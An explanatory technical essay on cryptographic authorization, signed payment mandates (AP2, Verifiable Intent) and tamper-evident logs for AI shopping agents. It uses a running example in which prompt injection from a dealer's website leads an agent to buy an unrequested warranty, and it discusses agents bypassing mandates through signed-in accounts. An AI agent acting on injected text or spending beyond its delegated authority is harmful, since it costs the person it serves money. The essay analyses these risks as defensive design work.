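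The rule about subsets does not stop several agents from overspending together. If the shopping agent gives two buying agents $17,000 each, both grants are smaller than Ana's, but together the agents could spend $34,000 on two vans. The bank can prevent this by keeping a running total of all spending that derives from Ana's grant, though this is harder when several banks are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies cumulative limits as the requirement that existing mechanisms satisfy least, although its examples concern information rather than money. For example, an agent allowed to read a person's calendar, location and email can work out things that none of the three shows on its own.

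Cancellation is also difficult. Contacting the original company before every action would be slow and would reveal to that company where its customers' agents are shopping. Reece would instead have the relying party keep a local list of canceled grants and refuse to act if the list is too old. Suppose the limit is ten minutes and Ana cancels at one o'clock. If the agent tries to pay at two, the bank will refuse the payment because its list either includes her cancellation or is too old. For up to ten minutes after she cancels, though, a payment could still go through.

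### Recording the chain: Human Delegation Provenance

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) records a person's authorization and every later handover in one token. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token with a version number and five main parts: a header with an expiry time and a session identifier, the principal's identity, the scope of the authorization, the list of handovers, and a signature. The scope includes a statement of intent in ordinary language and can list permitted tools and limit the number of handovers.

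The token's issuer first signs the header, the principal's identity and the scope:

*s*₀ = Sign(issuer's key, header ‖ principal ‖ scope)

Each agent then adds an entry *h* with its identity, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on entry *n* covers the original signature and everything since:

*sₙ* = Sign(issuer's key, *s*₀ ‖ *h*₁ ‖ … ‖ *hₙ*)

Changing or removing an earlier entry therefore invalidates every signature after it.

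The recipient of a token checks seven things: the version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the number of handovers, and the session. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can verify the token offline. According to Dalugoda, verifying a chain of ten takes under two milliseconds.

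None of the seven checks compares an action with the scope. Dalugoda describes HDP as a record and leaves enforcement to other software. If the negotiating agent added the entry "pay dealer $17,400", with a valid signature and within the maximum number of handovers, the token would pass.

In version 0.1, the issuer makes every signature with its own key, including those on the agents' entries. If the issuer is the agent company, it could create the entire chain, including the record of Ana's approval, without involving her or the other agents. Version 0.2 is planned to give agents separate keys. HDP also has no list of canceled tokens, and a token lasts 24 hours by default, so HDP alone would not stop an agent from paying an hour after Ana changed her mind.

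HDP could still help an investigator, because an action with no matching entry suggests that an agent acted outside the recorded chain. But if the dealer's hidden text led the agent to add "buy the warranty Ana requested" to the summary, the false summary would still have a valid signature.

Developers can use HDP through a published TypeScript toolkit and Python integrations, but its IETF document is still an individual draft. According to Dalugoda's summary of the *2025 AI Agent Index*, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 deployed systems surveyed that signed its requests cryptographically.

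### Adding the person's approval: the Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) goes further than HDP by requiring a signature from the person's own passkey. The paper is mainly about coding agents, which often use passwords and tokens stored on a developer's computer. In one 2025 attack, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The design keeps such credentials out of the agent's reach.

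The design separates the agent from two other pieces of software. The runtime starts the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator runs separately, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests for it. The runtime supplies the address of each website, so a deceptive page cannot trick the agent into signing in to a fake bank website.

Ana would sign a mandate with her passkey before the agent started. The mandate would name the agent's key, the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and the expiry time. Suppose Ana's mandate allows one payment of up to $18,000 for a used van and requires fresh approval for any add-on. If the agent then tries to buy the van and the warranty, the process is as follows.

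1. The agent asks the authenticator to approve a payment of $17,400, including $2,000 for a non-refundable warranty.
2. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate and finds that the warranty needs Ana's approval.
3. It prepares a record containing the action, the bank's address, a one-time challenge from the bank, a hash of the mandate and a counter. It also sets two flags, one stating that the action is within the mandate ("mb") and one stating that a human approved this particular action ("ha").
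4. Ana's phone shows her the purchase. If she agrees, her passkey signs a hash of the record.
5. The authenticator signs the record with the agent's key for that bank and sends it with Ana's signature.
6. The bank verifies both signatures. It also checks its own address, the challenge, the counter, the mandate, the action and how well the hardware protects the agent's key. If everything matches, it issues a short-lived access token that only this agent's key can use.

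For a routine payment with only the "mb" flag, the bank can show that Ana approved a set of limits and that software found the payment within them. With the "ha" flag and her signature, it can show that her passkey was used to approve the specific payment. She and the dealer would no longer need to argue about what "a used van" covers, though they could still argue about what she saw and understood. If Ana ignored the request on her phone, the bank would refuse the purchase.

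All of this depends on the dealer listing the warranty separately. If the order describes a "van package" for $17,400, the authenticator cannot detect the add-on. People may also approve requests without reading them, a problem Ganesan acknowledges needs study. An attacker with administrator access to the computer could defeat the check that decides which programs may request signatures. The Agent Authenticator is only a design so far, with no full implementation or measurements.

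The rule that add-ons need Ana's approval must also still apply after every handover. Ganesan requires each child mandate to be a subset of its parent. Reece adds that an agent may make an approval requirement stricter but never remove it. Reece also requires that each approval authorize only one action and that a refused attempt not use it up. Otherwise, someone could deliberately submit slightly wrong requests until Ana's approvals ran out. Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, report that they can tie an approval to an exact action and prevent its reuse. Neither yet carries the approval requirement fully through a chain, so a relying party may not learn of it from the chain alone. Reece reports implementing all the requirements but has not published the details.

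### Can cryptography close the intent gap?

Proof that a key signed something does not prove that the key's owner meant the result. This difference is called the intent gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review, attributes the gap to the language model, whose reasoning comes between the person's goal and the final action and leaves no cryptographic record. The gap is widest in long chains, where the person approves only a broad goal. The review concludes that more cryptography cannot close the gap.

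Even if every agent signed its handover and the bank had a proof of the kind Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose, the evidence would not show whether Ana wanted a warranty when she gave her original instruction. She may never have thought about it, in which case she made no decision for the cryptography to preserve.

Cryptography contributes much more to the proof if Ana approves the exact purchase, because her signature then ties her approval to the payment. The review attributes closing the gap to the person's involvement, which is fair, but that involvement would be weak evidence without a link to the payment.

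Reece separates what such an approval can prove into three levels. A signature can show which text the system committed to presenting. Further evidence, perhaps from the phone's hardware, might show that the text appeared on the screen. Neither shows that Ana read or understood it.

Some problems that look like part of the intent gap have technical solutions. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish proof that a request was authorized from proof that the service then carried out that same request. The paper leaves open how to connect the two, but secure hardware and better protocols could help because the problem concerns the behavior of machines rather than anyone's thoughts. Software can also limit the effect of a hijacked agent. CaMeL, a research system described in the review, takes its sequence of steps only from the user's request. Text on a dealer's website therefore cannot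 add a step such as "buy the warranty", even if it manipulates the language model. The review's two ways of closing the gap, human approval and formal proof, leave out this useful way of narrowing it, which works without a signature or a question to the user.

Cryptography is also better at showing that an approval is missing than at showing what a person meant. If Ana's mandate required her signature for any add-on and the bank has no such signature, the agent bought the warranty without the required approval, and Ana would not have to prove what she was thinking. This works only if the agent had no other way to pay. Reece warns that an agent may also have access to the person's own passwords or a browser that is still signed in. It could then bypass the mandate, and the bank might record the payment as Ana's own. Anyone who gives an agent a limited token should therefore keep the agent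 away from accounts where they are already signed in.

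## Signed mandates for purchases by agents

Ana's bank paid for the van because her agent had a token that allowed payments in general and included nothing about vans or warranties. A signed mandate can supply that detail. A mandate is closed if it names one exact transaction, and open if it sets limits for a deal that nobody has found yet.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who makes the mandates, who checks them and what each check involves. It leaves product catalogs and shopping baskets to other standards, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP).

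### Five roles and a trusted surface

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds the van and puts the order together.
- The *credential provider* supplies a means of payment after checking that the agent may use it. For Ana, this could be her bank.
- The *merchant* is the dealer, who signs the terms of the sale and checks that the agent may buy these items.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles payments for the dealer and checks that each one belongs to the right sale.
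- The *trusted surface* is the screen where Ana reads and approves a mandate.

One company can play several or all of these five roles, as long as it performs the duties of each. The evidence is then less independent, because the same company runs the agent, displays the terms and checks the result.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker. A language model therefore must not run the trusted surface, and conventional software must perform every check the protocol calls for. The shopping agent will still normally be a language model, and the merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use one to communicate.

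If a language model ran Ana's approval screen, hidden text from the dealer's website might lead it to describe the order as "Van, all fees included" or to treat "let me think about it" as a yes. Hidden text can't cause either error in a simple program that displays the fields of the mandate and waits for a fingerprint.

However, the trusted surface only displays the mandate, which the shopping agent drafts. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. A hijacked agent could draft a mandate that allows a warranty, and the trusted surface would display it, so Ana would be protected only if she noticed the warranty.

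An example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* shows another way this could go wrong. An agent asks a digital wallet to approve the purchase of a rabbit for $150. In its request, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates for the wallet to sign. If the wallet displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates, a hijacked agent could show Ana "Van, $15,400" and get her signature on a purchase for $17,400, much as the Bybit attackers did with the exchange's signers. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user the content of the mandate, so a compliant wallet should catch this, but the example does not describe any comparison. A trusted surface would be safer if it generated the display from the mandates and ignored the agent's text.

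### What the mandates contain

Before anyone approves a purchase, the dealer signs a checkout, a digital record of the items, prices and total. Two mandates then refer to this checkout.

The checkout mandate goes to the dealer and covers what the agent may buy. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the closed form contains *D* and its hash. (Articles about earlier versions of AP2 may call the corresponding record a "CartMandate".) The payment mandate goes to the bank, the processor and the card network, if there is one. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, it includes the payee, the amount, the card or account, and the same hash of *D*, here called the transaction ID.

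H(*D*) = checkout hash = transaction ID

The hash ties the payment to one order without revealing what is in it. This protects Ana's privacy, since her bank doesn't need to know what she buys. But the bank sees only a payment of $17,400 to a dealer, and can't see anything about a warranty. Only someone who has both mandates can see the whole purchase.

The open forms contain limits, which AP2 calls constraints. Version 0.2 defines two for checkouts, which restrict the merchants and the items. It defines eight for payments:

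- a minimum and maximum amount
- the permitted payees
- the permitted cards or accounts
- the permitted payment initiation services, which start bank transfers for a customer
- the dates on which payment may take place
- how often the agent may use the mandate again
- a total budget for repeated use
- a link to a particular open checkout mandate

None of the standard limits concerns refunds, so Ana could not use them to rule out non-refundable purchases. Developers can define new limits if they specify how to evaluate them.

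### Who vouches for the approval

A dealer who receives a mandate needs some reason to believe that Ana approved it. AP2 offers two models of trust.

In the *user credential* model, an issuer that the dealer trusts, such as Ana's bank, gives her a digital credential in advance. The app that holds it acts as the trusted surface and signs mandates with the credential's key. The dealer relies on the issuer to make sure the app signs only after Ana consents. One credential works with many agents, and the dealer doesn't need to know anything about the companies that run them.

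In the *trusted agent provider* model, the company that runs the agent displays the mandate in its own app and signs it with its own key. This is easier to set up because nobody has to issue Ana a credential. But the dealer has to decide whether to trust each agent company, and the company has to prevent the agent from accessing its signing key.

AP2's *Flow Examples* labels the signing key "user_sk" in both models, which obscures a big difference in the evidence. The label suggests the user's secret key, but in the provider model the key belongs to the company. Ana signs nothing, and the mandate proves only that the company vouched for her approval. If a fault in the company's app skipped the approval screen, the signature would look the same. As with robo-signing, the party vouching for the approval also has a stake in whether it was given.

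The user credential model provides clearly better evidence for a $17,400 van purchase, though the provider model may be good enough for groceries. AP2 also mentions the possibility of trusting a user's passkey directly, but version 0.2 does not specify how.

### The van purchase with Ana present

Suppose Ana has a credential from her bank and is available when the agent finds the van. The purchase works as follows.

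1. The dealer's system signs the checkout: "Used van, $15,400. Warranty, non-refundable, $2,000. Total $17,400."
2. The agent selects one of Ana's payment methods and drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
3. The trusted surface displays them. Ana reads them, agrees and touches the fingerprint sensor.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the key for her credential and returns them to the agent.
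5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the bank, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the dealer. The dealer compares the mandate with the current order and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the payment mandate contains the hash of this checkout. The processor and the dealer each return a signed receipt.

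If Ana had gone through these steps, the dealer would have her signature on an order that listed the warranty. If the dealer raised the price afterward, the hash would no longer match. She might still have misunderstood "non-refundable", but she couldn't say she had agreed only to a van.

Unless the dealer stated in the checkout that the warranty was non-refundable, the record does not show it. AP2 does not specify what a checkout must contain, although its published example, for a pair of sneakers, includes a line about returns. A dealer who left out the refund terms would still have a valid mandate for a $2,000 warranty.

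According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure when the buyer is present, because the merchant can interact directly with the buyer's screen. The mandates are more useful when the buyer is away.

### The van purchase with Ana absent

This time, Ana gives her instruction on Wednesday evening and goes to bed.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that names three acceptable dealers, and an open payment mandate for at most $18,000, payable to one of them. Both expire on Friday at 6 p.m.
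2. The trusted surface displays these limits. Ana approves them with her fingerprint, and the surface signs.
3. On Thursday, the agent finds the van at one of the three dealers. The dealer signs the same $17,400 checkout as before, including the warranty.
4. The agent fills in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this deal, and signs them with its own key.
5. The bank receives the open and closed payment mandates, and the dealer receives the open and closed checkout mandates. If their checks succeed, the payment goes through as before.

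The open mandates contain the agent's public key, which protects them from theft the same way key binding protects a token. The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can combine Ana's budget for a van with her shopping list for something else.

The purchase should go through only if five conditions hold:

1. *Signatures.* A trusted party signed the open mandates, the agent key named in them signed the closed mandates, and the dealer signed *D*.
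2. *Hashes.* H(*D*) equals both the checkout hash and the transaction ID. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, and the open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate.
3. *Constraints.* The deal satisfies every limit in the open mandates and keeps any value they fixed in advance. A limit that the verifier's software does not recognize counts as failed.
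4. *Expiry.* No mandate has expired.
5. *No earlier use.* The agent has not already used the open mandates, unless they allow repeated purchases.

Running the disputed purchase through these conditions gives:

| Condition | The $17,400 purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Ana's credential key, the agent's key and the dealer's key all match | Pass |
| Hashes | All match | Pass |
| Amount | $17,400 ≤ $18,000 | Pass |
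| Dealer and payee | One of the three dealers | Pass |
| Expiry | Thursday is before Friday at 6 p.m. | Pass |
| No earlier use | First purchase | Pass |

The warranty passes because none of the limits mentioned it. The mandates would give Ana's bank much better evidence than the OAuth token did, but that evidence would support the dealer. It would prove that Ana approved a limit of $18,000 and that the purchase fell within it, neither of which she disputes.

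### A limit that excludes the warranty

Ana could have prevented the purchase with the limit on items, which lists acceptable items by their identification numbers, often the seller's stock codes. It is strict about extras. If the mandate requires a total of *q* items, the checkout contains *n*, and *m* of them can be matched to the list, the order passes only if

*m* = *q* = *n*

For an order containing just the van, all three numbers are 1. Adding the warranty makes *n* equal to 2, so the order fails.

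| Limit on items | Dealer's checkout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Van and warranty on separate lines | Accept |
| This van only | Van and warranty on separate lines | Reject |
| This van only | One line with the van's number, "van with warranty", $17,400 | Accept |
| "No add-ons", which the dealer's software does not recognize | Van and warranty on separate lines | Reject, and perhaps ask Ana |

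The "van with warranty" order passes because the rule compares only identification numbers, not descriptions or prices. A $16,000 payment limit would have stopped it, but could also have ruled out a slightly more expensive van. The "no add-ons" order shows a sensible safety feature. When a verifier cannot evaluate a limit, it returns an error, and the agent can then ask Ana to approve the exact deal.

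Identification numbers work well for sneakers, where the buyer knows the model in advance. Every used van is different, so "any used van in good condition" has no number. The agent could instead show Ana ten vans on Wednesday evening and list their numbers in the mandate with a quantity of one. It could then buy whichever was still available, without a warranty. If Ana wanted the agent to consider vans not yet advertised, it would have to leave out the limit on items or ask her again.

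A more serious weakness is that the dealer enforces the limit on items. Ana's bank receives only the payment mandate, and the processor checks that the hashes match but not that the items were allowed. A dealer who wanted to sell the warranty could skip the item check, and the payment would still go through.

Anyone who later examined both mandates would find the violation, because AP2 requires whoever verifies the records in a dispute to repeat the merchant's checks. Ana could then show that the sale broke her signed limits, but only after the money had gone, and only if somebody had kept the checkout mandate.

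### How far the limits contain a hijacked agent

AP2 relies on a mandate's limits to contain the damage if prompt injection causes an agent to choose a bad or malicious product. With Ana's mandates, the worst outcome is that she pays one of three dealers $18,000 for something useless. Without the list of dealers, the money could go to anyone who accepted the mandate. A loose mandate therefore gives a hijacked agent nearly as much freedom as a payment token with a spending limit.

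The rule against using a mandate twice is weaker than the other conditions because it relies mainly on the shopping agent, which AP2 assumes an attacker might control. The agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. Banks, card networks and processors "may" reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. The security section assigns the agent's duty to its "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model. This looks like a drafting error, because the implementation notes suggest that ordinary code could check each closed mandate before signing it.

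If a hijacked agent took Ana's mandate to two of the dealers, each would see one valid order for $17,400. Her bank would see both payments and could refuse the second, so a cautious bank should always make this check, even though it is optional.

A budget for several purchases also needs a running total, which is hard to keep when several banks are involved. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, a draft framework from EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, proposes shared "Intent Services" that authorized companies could use to register, look up and manage a customer's instructions. This might solve the problem, but it would also create a central record of what people had asked their agents to buy, which AP2 is designed to avoid sharing.

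### Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard and Google, is a format for the signed records behind a purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a version 0.1 draft, arranges these records in layers. Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one.

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, such as a card issuer | Ana's email address, the last four digits of her card and her device's public key | About 1 year |
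| 2, Ana present | Ana's device key | The final checkout and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, Ana absent | Ana's device key | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, Ana absent | The agent's key | The final payment, for the card network, and the final checkout, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

If Ana is present, two layers are enough, and the agent only forwards what she signed. If she is absent, a dealer can trace the final order from the agent's key to her device's key and then to the card issuer.

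The layers correspond closely to AP2's user credential model. Layer 1 serves as the credential, layer 2 is a closed or open mandate, and layer 3 contains the closed mandates that the agent signs. As in AP2, a shared hash links the payment to the checkout. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* confirms that the framework is aligned with AP2 and UCP but is also meant to work with other protocols.

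Verifiable Intent provides better evidence than AP2's provider model because a key on the user's own device always signs layer 2. An agent company could not forge Ana's approval with only its own key. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* says the framework brings "passkey-grade trust" to agents' transactions. That level of trust depends on how each issuer sets up and protects the device key, since the specification does not cover key management.

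The 30-day maximum for open limits is long for a single purchase. If Ana signed on June 1, bought a van from a neighbor on June 10 and forgot about her agent, it could still buy another van on June 29. The five-minute lifetime of layer 3 would not prevent this, because the agent creates that layer only when it buys. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its examples last one hour.

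The limits in Verifiable Intent also leave room for dispute. In Mastercard's example, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", software can enforce the $300 limit and the shop, but product names, brands, colors and sizes are for information only. The draft mentions permitted items among the limits that the signature protects, but it lists only the amount, payee and merchant as limits that machines enforce. If Ana's request for "a used van, no warranty" ended up in a descriptive field, it would be good evidence of what she wanted but would not stop the sale.

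Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, propose extending the vocabulary. They point out that the existing limits describe the transaction but not its circumstances, such as whether a trading venue is open. Their proposal was an individual draft, due to expire on November 12, 2026.

The name "Verifiable Intent" overstates what the format can do. Mastercard describes the format more carefully, as evidence that an agent acted within the scope a person delegated. Ana's purchase was within that scope.

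### What the specifications leave out

According to AP2, once all the checks have succeeded, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". When Ana is absent, however, the records would show both the limits she saw on Wednesday and the checkout the dealer created on Thursday, which she never saw. They would not show whether she understood the limits she approved.

Neither specification sets out how to decide disputes. Under AP2's design, a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the customer's complaint, but who bears the loss depends on the law and the networks' rules.

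AP2 also sets no period for keeping the records, which are spread among several companies. The dealer or the shopping agent may have the checkout mandate, while the bank, the network, the processor or the agent may have the payment mandate. If Ana disputes the warranty a year later, her bank will need a checkout mandate that it never received. According to AP2, an automatic way to request one by transaction ID would have "substantial utility", but version 0.2 does not include it. Companies also have to keep the original encoded records, because they cannot recompute the hashes reliably from a readable summary.

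AP2 also does not cover delegation between agents, although its designers think the protocol could support it. If Ana's shopping agent hired a negotiating agent, the parties would need something like the chains in the previous section to show that authority had narrowed at each handover.

AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but its verification rules do not require the dealer or the bank to check whether Ana has withdrawn one. A short expiry time is her main protection if she changes her mind, especially if the agent malfunctions and ignores her cancellation.

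Version 0.2 still contains inconsistencies that could affect real purchases. The maximum amount must be a whole number of cents, so Ana's $18,000 becomes 1,800,000, but the accompanying example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program wrote Ana's limit as 18000 and another read it as cents, the agent couldn't make a purchase over $180. If a program read 1,800,000 as dollars, the agent could spend $1.8 million. The UCP documentation also describes AP2 as "internally inconsistent" about which kinds of signature dealers may use on a checkout. Developers can fix both problems easily, but until they do, one program could accept a mandate that another rejects, even if both follow the document.

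### From draft to everyday use

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, around the release of version 0.2. According to AP2, standardization will continue in two of the alliance's technical working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments. The donation gives banks and Google's competitors a say in the protocol and should make it easier for them to adopt. Mastercard has also published the Verifiable Intent specification and sample software for anyone to use, and intends the specification to work with other payment networks.

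A published specification does not show that a particular bank or seller accepts mandates. Google's demonstration agents for AP2 use mock payment companies, and its documentation places purchases that people fully delegate to agents in "the near future". The documentation distinguishes these purchases from two Google services. One lets people buy directly within Gemini and Google's AI Mode, using UCP. The other completes a purchase on a shop's website at the user's direction. A purchase through either service therefore does not prove that anyone signed an AP2 mandate.

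A merchant that uses UCP can add AP2 as an extension. UCP then requires the merchant to include its signature in the checkout it sends to the agent. To find out whether a sale has this protection, a dealer should look for the signed mandates themselves and check whether Ana's key or the agent company's key signed them.

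## Receipts and logs that can be checked later

Suppose Ana disputes the warranty six months after the sale. An investigator would have to reconstruct the purchase from records of the terms she saw, her approval, the limits she gave the agent, what the agent did, the outcome, and the time of each step. No single company has all these records. The table assumes that Ana approved a mandate in her bank's app and that a separate company runs her agent.

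| Evidence | Who probably has it | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The text on the approval screen | The bank, which runs the app | Whether the screen mentioned add-ons |
| Ana's signature | The bank and the dealer | Whether her key approved anything |
| The agent's limits | The bank (payment limits) and the dealer (limits on items) | Whether the warranty was within them |
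| The agent's steps and the pages it read | The agent company | Whether hidden text on the dealer's website caused the purchase |
| The order | The dealer | That $2,000 of the money went on a warranty |
| The payment | The bank | That the dealer received the money |
| The times | Each company, by its own clock | Whether Ana canceled before the agent paid |

The checkout hash that AP2 gives the bank would expose an altered checkout. But if the dealer has deleted the checkout or refuses to hand it over, the hash proves only that one existed. The simplest fix is for each company to send Ana a complete signed copy at the time of the sale.

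The agent's own steps are harder to protect, because only the agent company sees them. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) points out that an auditor then has to rely on logs controlled by the company under investigation. An append-only log is meant to reduce that reliance, because people can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them.

### Hash chains

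In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry *e* and the previous hash:

*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*)

Suppose the agent company logs Ana's instruction, then the dealer's offer, then the payment. If an employee later deletes the warranty from the second entry, that entry's hash changes, and so does the third entry's. An auditor who wrote down the third hash on the day of the sale would see that it no longer matches.

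Without the auditor's copy, the company could edit the offer, recompute both hashes and present a chain that looks intact. It could also drop the payment from the end, since the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

### Merkle trees

To prove that an old entry belongs to a long chain, the company has to supply everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps combining pairs until one hash, the root, covers the whole log.

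Take a log of eight entries, where *a₃* is the hash of entry 3 and *a₁₂* is the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies three hashes: *a₄*, *a₁₂* and *a₅₈*, which covers entries 5 to 8. The investigator hashes entry 3 and computes

*a₃₄* = H(*a₃* ‖ *a₄*)

*a₁₄* = H(*a₁₂* ‖ *a₃₄*)

root = H(*a₁₄* ‖ *a₅₈*)

If the result matches the log's published root, entry 3 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ entries (about one million) has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

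The best-known use of Merkle trees for public logging is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also defines a consistency proof, which shows that the current log begins with an unchanged copy of an earlier version. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. An auditor who saved the log's signed root in June could therefore confirm in December that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries, without downloading them.

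### Why a sound log can still mislead

A tamper-evident log preserves false statements as reliably as true ones. If the agent company writes "Ana approved the warranty" on the day of the sale, the Merkle tree can prove years later that the company wrote it that day. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registering a statement in such a log to "a notarization procedure", because the service checks the signature and applies its own rules before recording the statement. Unlike a notary, the service does not meet the person or judge their state of mind. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not stop dishonest issuers, although it makes them accountable.

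A log can also be incomplete, and proofs about its entries cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. The best remedy is to require a log entry before the action can go ahead. Certificate Transparency's designers want browsers to eventually refuse any unlogged certificate, which would force issuers to log them all. Ana's bank could similarly refuse any large agent payment that arrives without an inclusion proof for her approval.

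Finally, a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions of the log. Suppose Ana cancels at one o'clock and the agent pays at two. The agent company could show Ana a version that includes her cancellation and show the dealer one that doesn't. Each version would have a valid root and valid proofs, so neither Ana nor the dealer could detect the deception alone.

They could detect it by comparing roots, which is the job of outside witnesses. A witness signs a new root only after checking the log's signature and a proof that the new version extends the one it last saw. If the bank insists on signatures from several witnesses, the company would have to deceive or recruit all of them. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires witnesses to have separate management and control of their keys, because several programs run by one company do not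 count as independent. Even honest witnesses can't confirm that the entries are true.

### Trustworthy times

Whether Ana canceled in time depends on the clocks of two companies that both have an interest in the answer. A time-stamping authority can supply a neutral time. It receives a hash of a record, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the record. The signed timestamp proves that the record existed by then, but not when the event it describes took place.

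A time recorded by an outside party also helps if someone steals a key. A thief who gets Ana's key in November can sign an "approval" and date it June. The signature would be valid, and nothing in it would reveal the false date. When it matters that a signature came before a theft, Schrock therefore requires independent evidence of the order, such as a log root that someone else accepted in June.

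### Signing the limits: the Delegation Receipt Protocol

Nelson's protocol deals with the risk that the agent company, which Nelson calls the operator, might change the agent's instructions after the user has agreed to them. Mandates mostly don't address this risk. For the van, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The operator shows Ana its instructions to the agent, along with the actions it wants permission for, the actions it must never take and a time window.
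2. Ana reviews these and signs them with her private key. The signed record, called a delegation receipt, includes a hash of the operator's instructions.
3. Someone submits the receipt to an append-only log, which returns a trusted time and an inclusion proof. The agent may not start before then.
4. Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks. It confirms, for example, that Ana has not canceled, that the action is on the permitted list, and that the operator's current instructions still match the hash.
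5. If an action is not on the list, the software blocks it. The agent can ask Ana to sign a "micro-receipt" for that action alone.
6. The software logs every decision, including refusals. A sudden run of refused actions may be a sign of prompt injection.

Suppose Ana signed while the operator's instructions read "decline optional extras", and the operator changed them that night to "accept extras that fit the budget". The hashes would no longer match, and the purchase should stop. If the instructions had allowed extras all along, the receipt would show that. Ana can also sign a cancellation and publish it in the same log, which would show whether she cancelled before the payment.

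The instruction check works only if the operator gives the checking software and the agent the same text. A dishonest operator could give the old text to the software and the new text to the agent. Nelson acknowledges that receipts alone cannot stop a compromised system from ignoring the result of a check, and proposes secure hardware and operating system controls. The defense against prompt injection has a similar weakness. Ana can list the sources from which the agent may take instructions, but the check applies only to actions that state their source, so an action that omits its source would pass.

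The permissions may also be too coarse. Nelson requires each one to be a pair of an operation and a resource rather than ordinary language, but concedes that someone who permits writing to a calendar may not mean to permit deleting every event in it. As a partial remedy, the agent can rehearse the task in a simulation so that the user sees what it tries to do. Ana would learn about the warranty from a rehearsal only if the simulated dealer offered one.

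### Signing the exact act: EMILIA receipts

Schrock's EMILIA protocol records a person's approval of one exact action. It is mainly for organizations, and the draft's example is the release of a $2.4 million bank transfer that needs two approvers. The agent that proposes an action can never approve it. For Ana's purchase, with one approver, it would work like this:

1. Software writes out the proposed purchase, including the van, the warranty and both prices, and hashes it.
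2. A coordinating service prepares an approval request containing that hash, Ana's identifier, the bank's address, the version of the rules that apply, a one-time number and an expiry time. The requests in the draft's examples last 15 minutes.
3. Ana's phone displays the purchase from the same data that produced the hash. If she agrees, her passkey signs a hash of the request after checking her fingerprint or PIN. If she refuses, her key signs the refusal.
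4. The bank checks the approval before paying. If it cannot complete a check, perhaps because the list of canceled keys is unavailable, it must treat the result as undetermined and not as a pass.
5. The bank marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it there again.
6. The service adds the record to a Merkle log and issues a receipt containing the purchase, the signature and an inclusion proof. An investigator who already has the right public keys can check it without contacting anyone.

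An EMILIA receipt would resolve more of Ana's dispute than a delegation receipt, because it would show whether her key approved a purchase that listed the warranty. The investigator would still need the payment record to confirm that the bank paid. The receipt also would not show what appeared on her screen unless the bank required the optional evidence that ties the displayed text to the purchase.

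The receipt also depends on a directory that matches keys to people. If the EMILIA service alone controlled the directory, it could register its own key under Ana's name and approve anything. Schrock therefore wants the organization that relies on the approvals to sign the directory with its own key. For a consumer, her bank would be the obvious choice.

Schrock also distinguishes systems that enforce approvals from those that only record them. In the strongest version, the bank itself refuses to pay without a valid approval, while in the weakest, the payment goes ahead regardless and the receipt is only for audit. A missing receipt suggests a bypass only where the system enforces approvals.

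### The status of the two drafts

Both protocols are internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Its status page for Schrock's draft lists it as an individual document with no intended status, and Nelson told an IETF mailing list that the delegation draft was an individual submission. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues completed the IETF's process and became a standards-track document in June 2026. It defines how to log signed statements but doesn't define how to obtain a person's approval.

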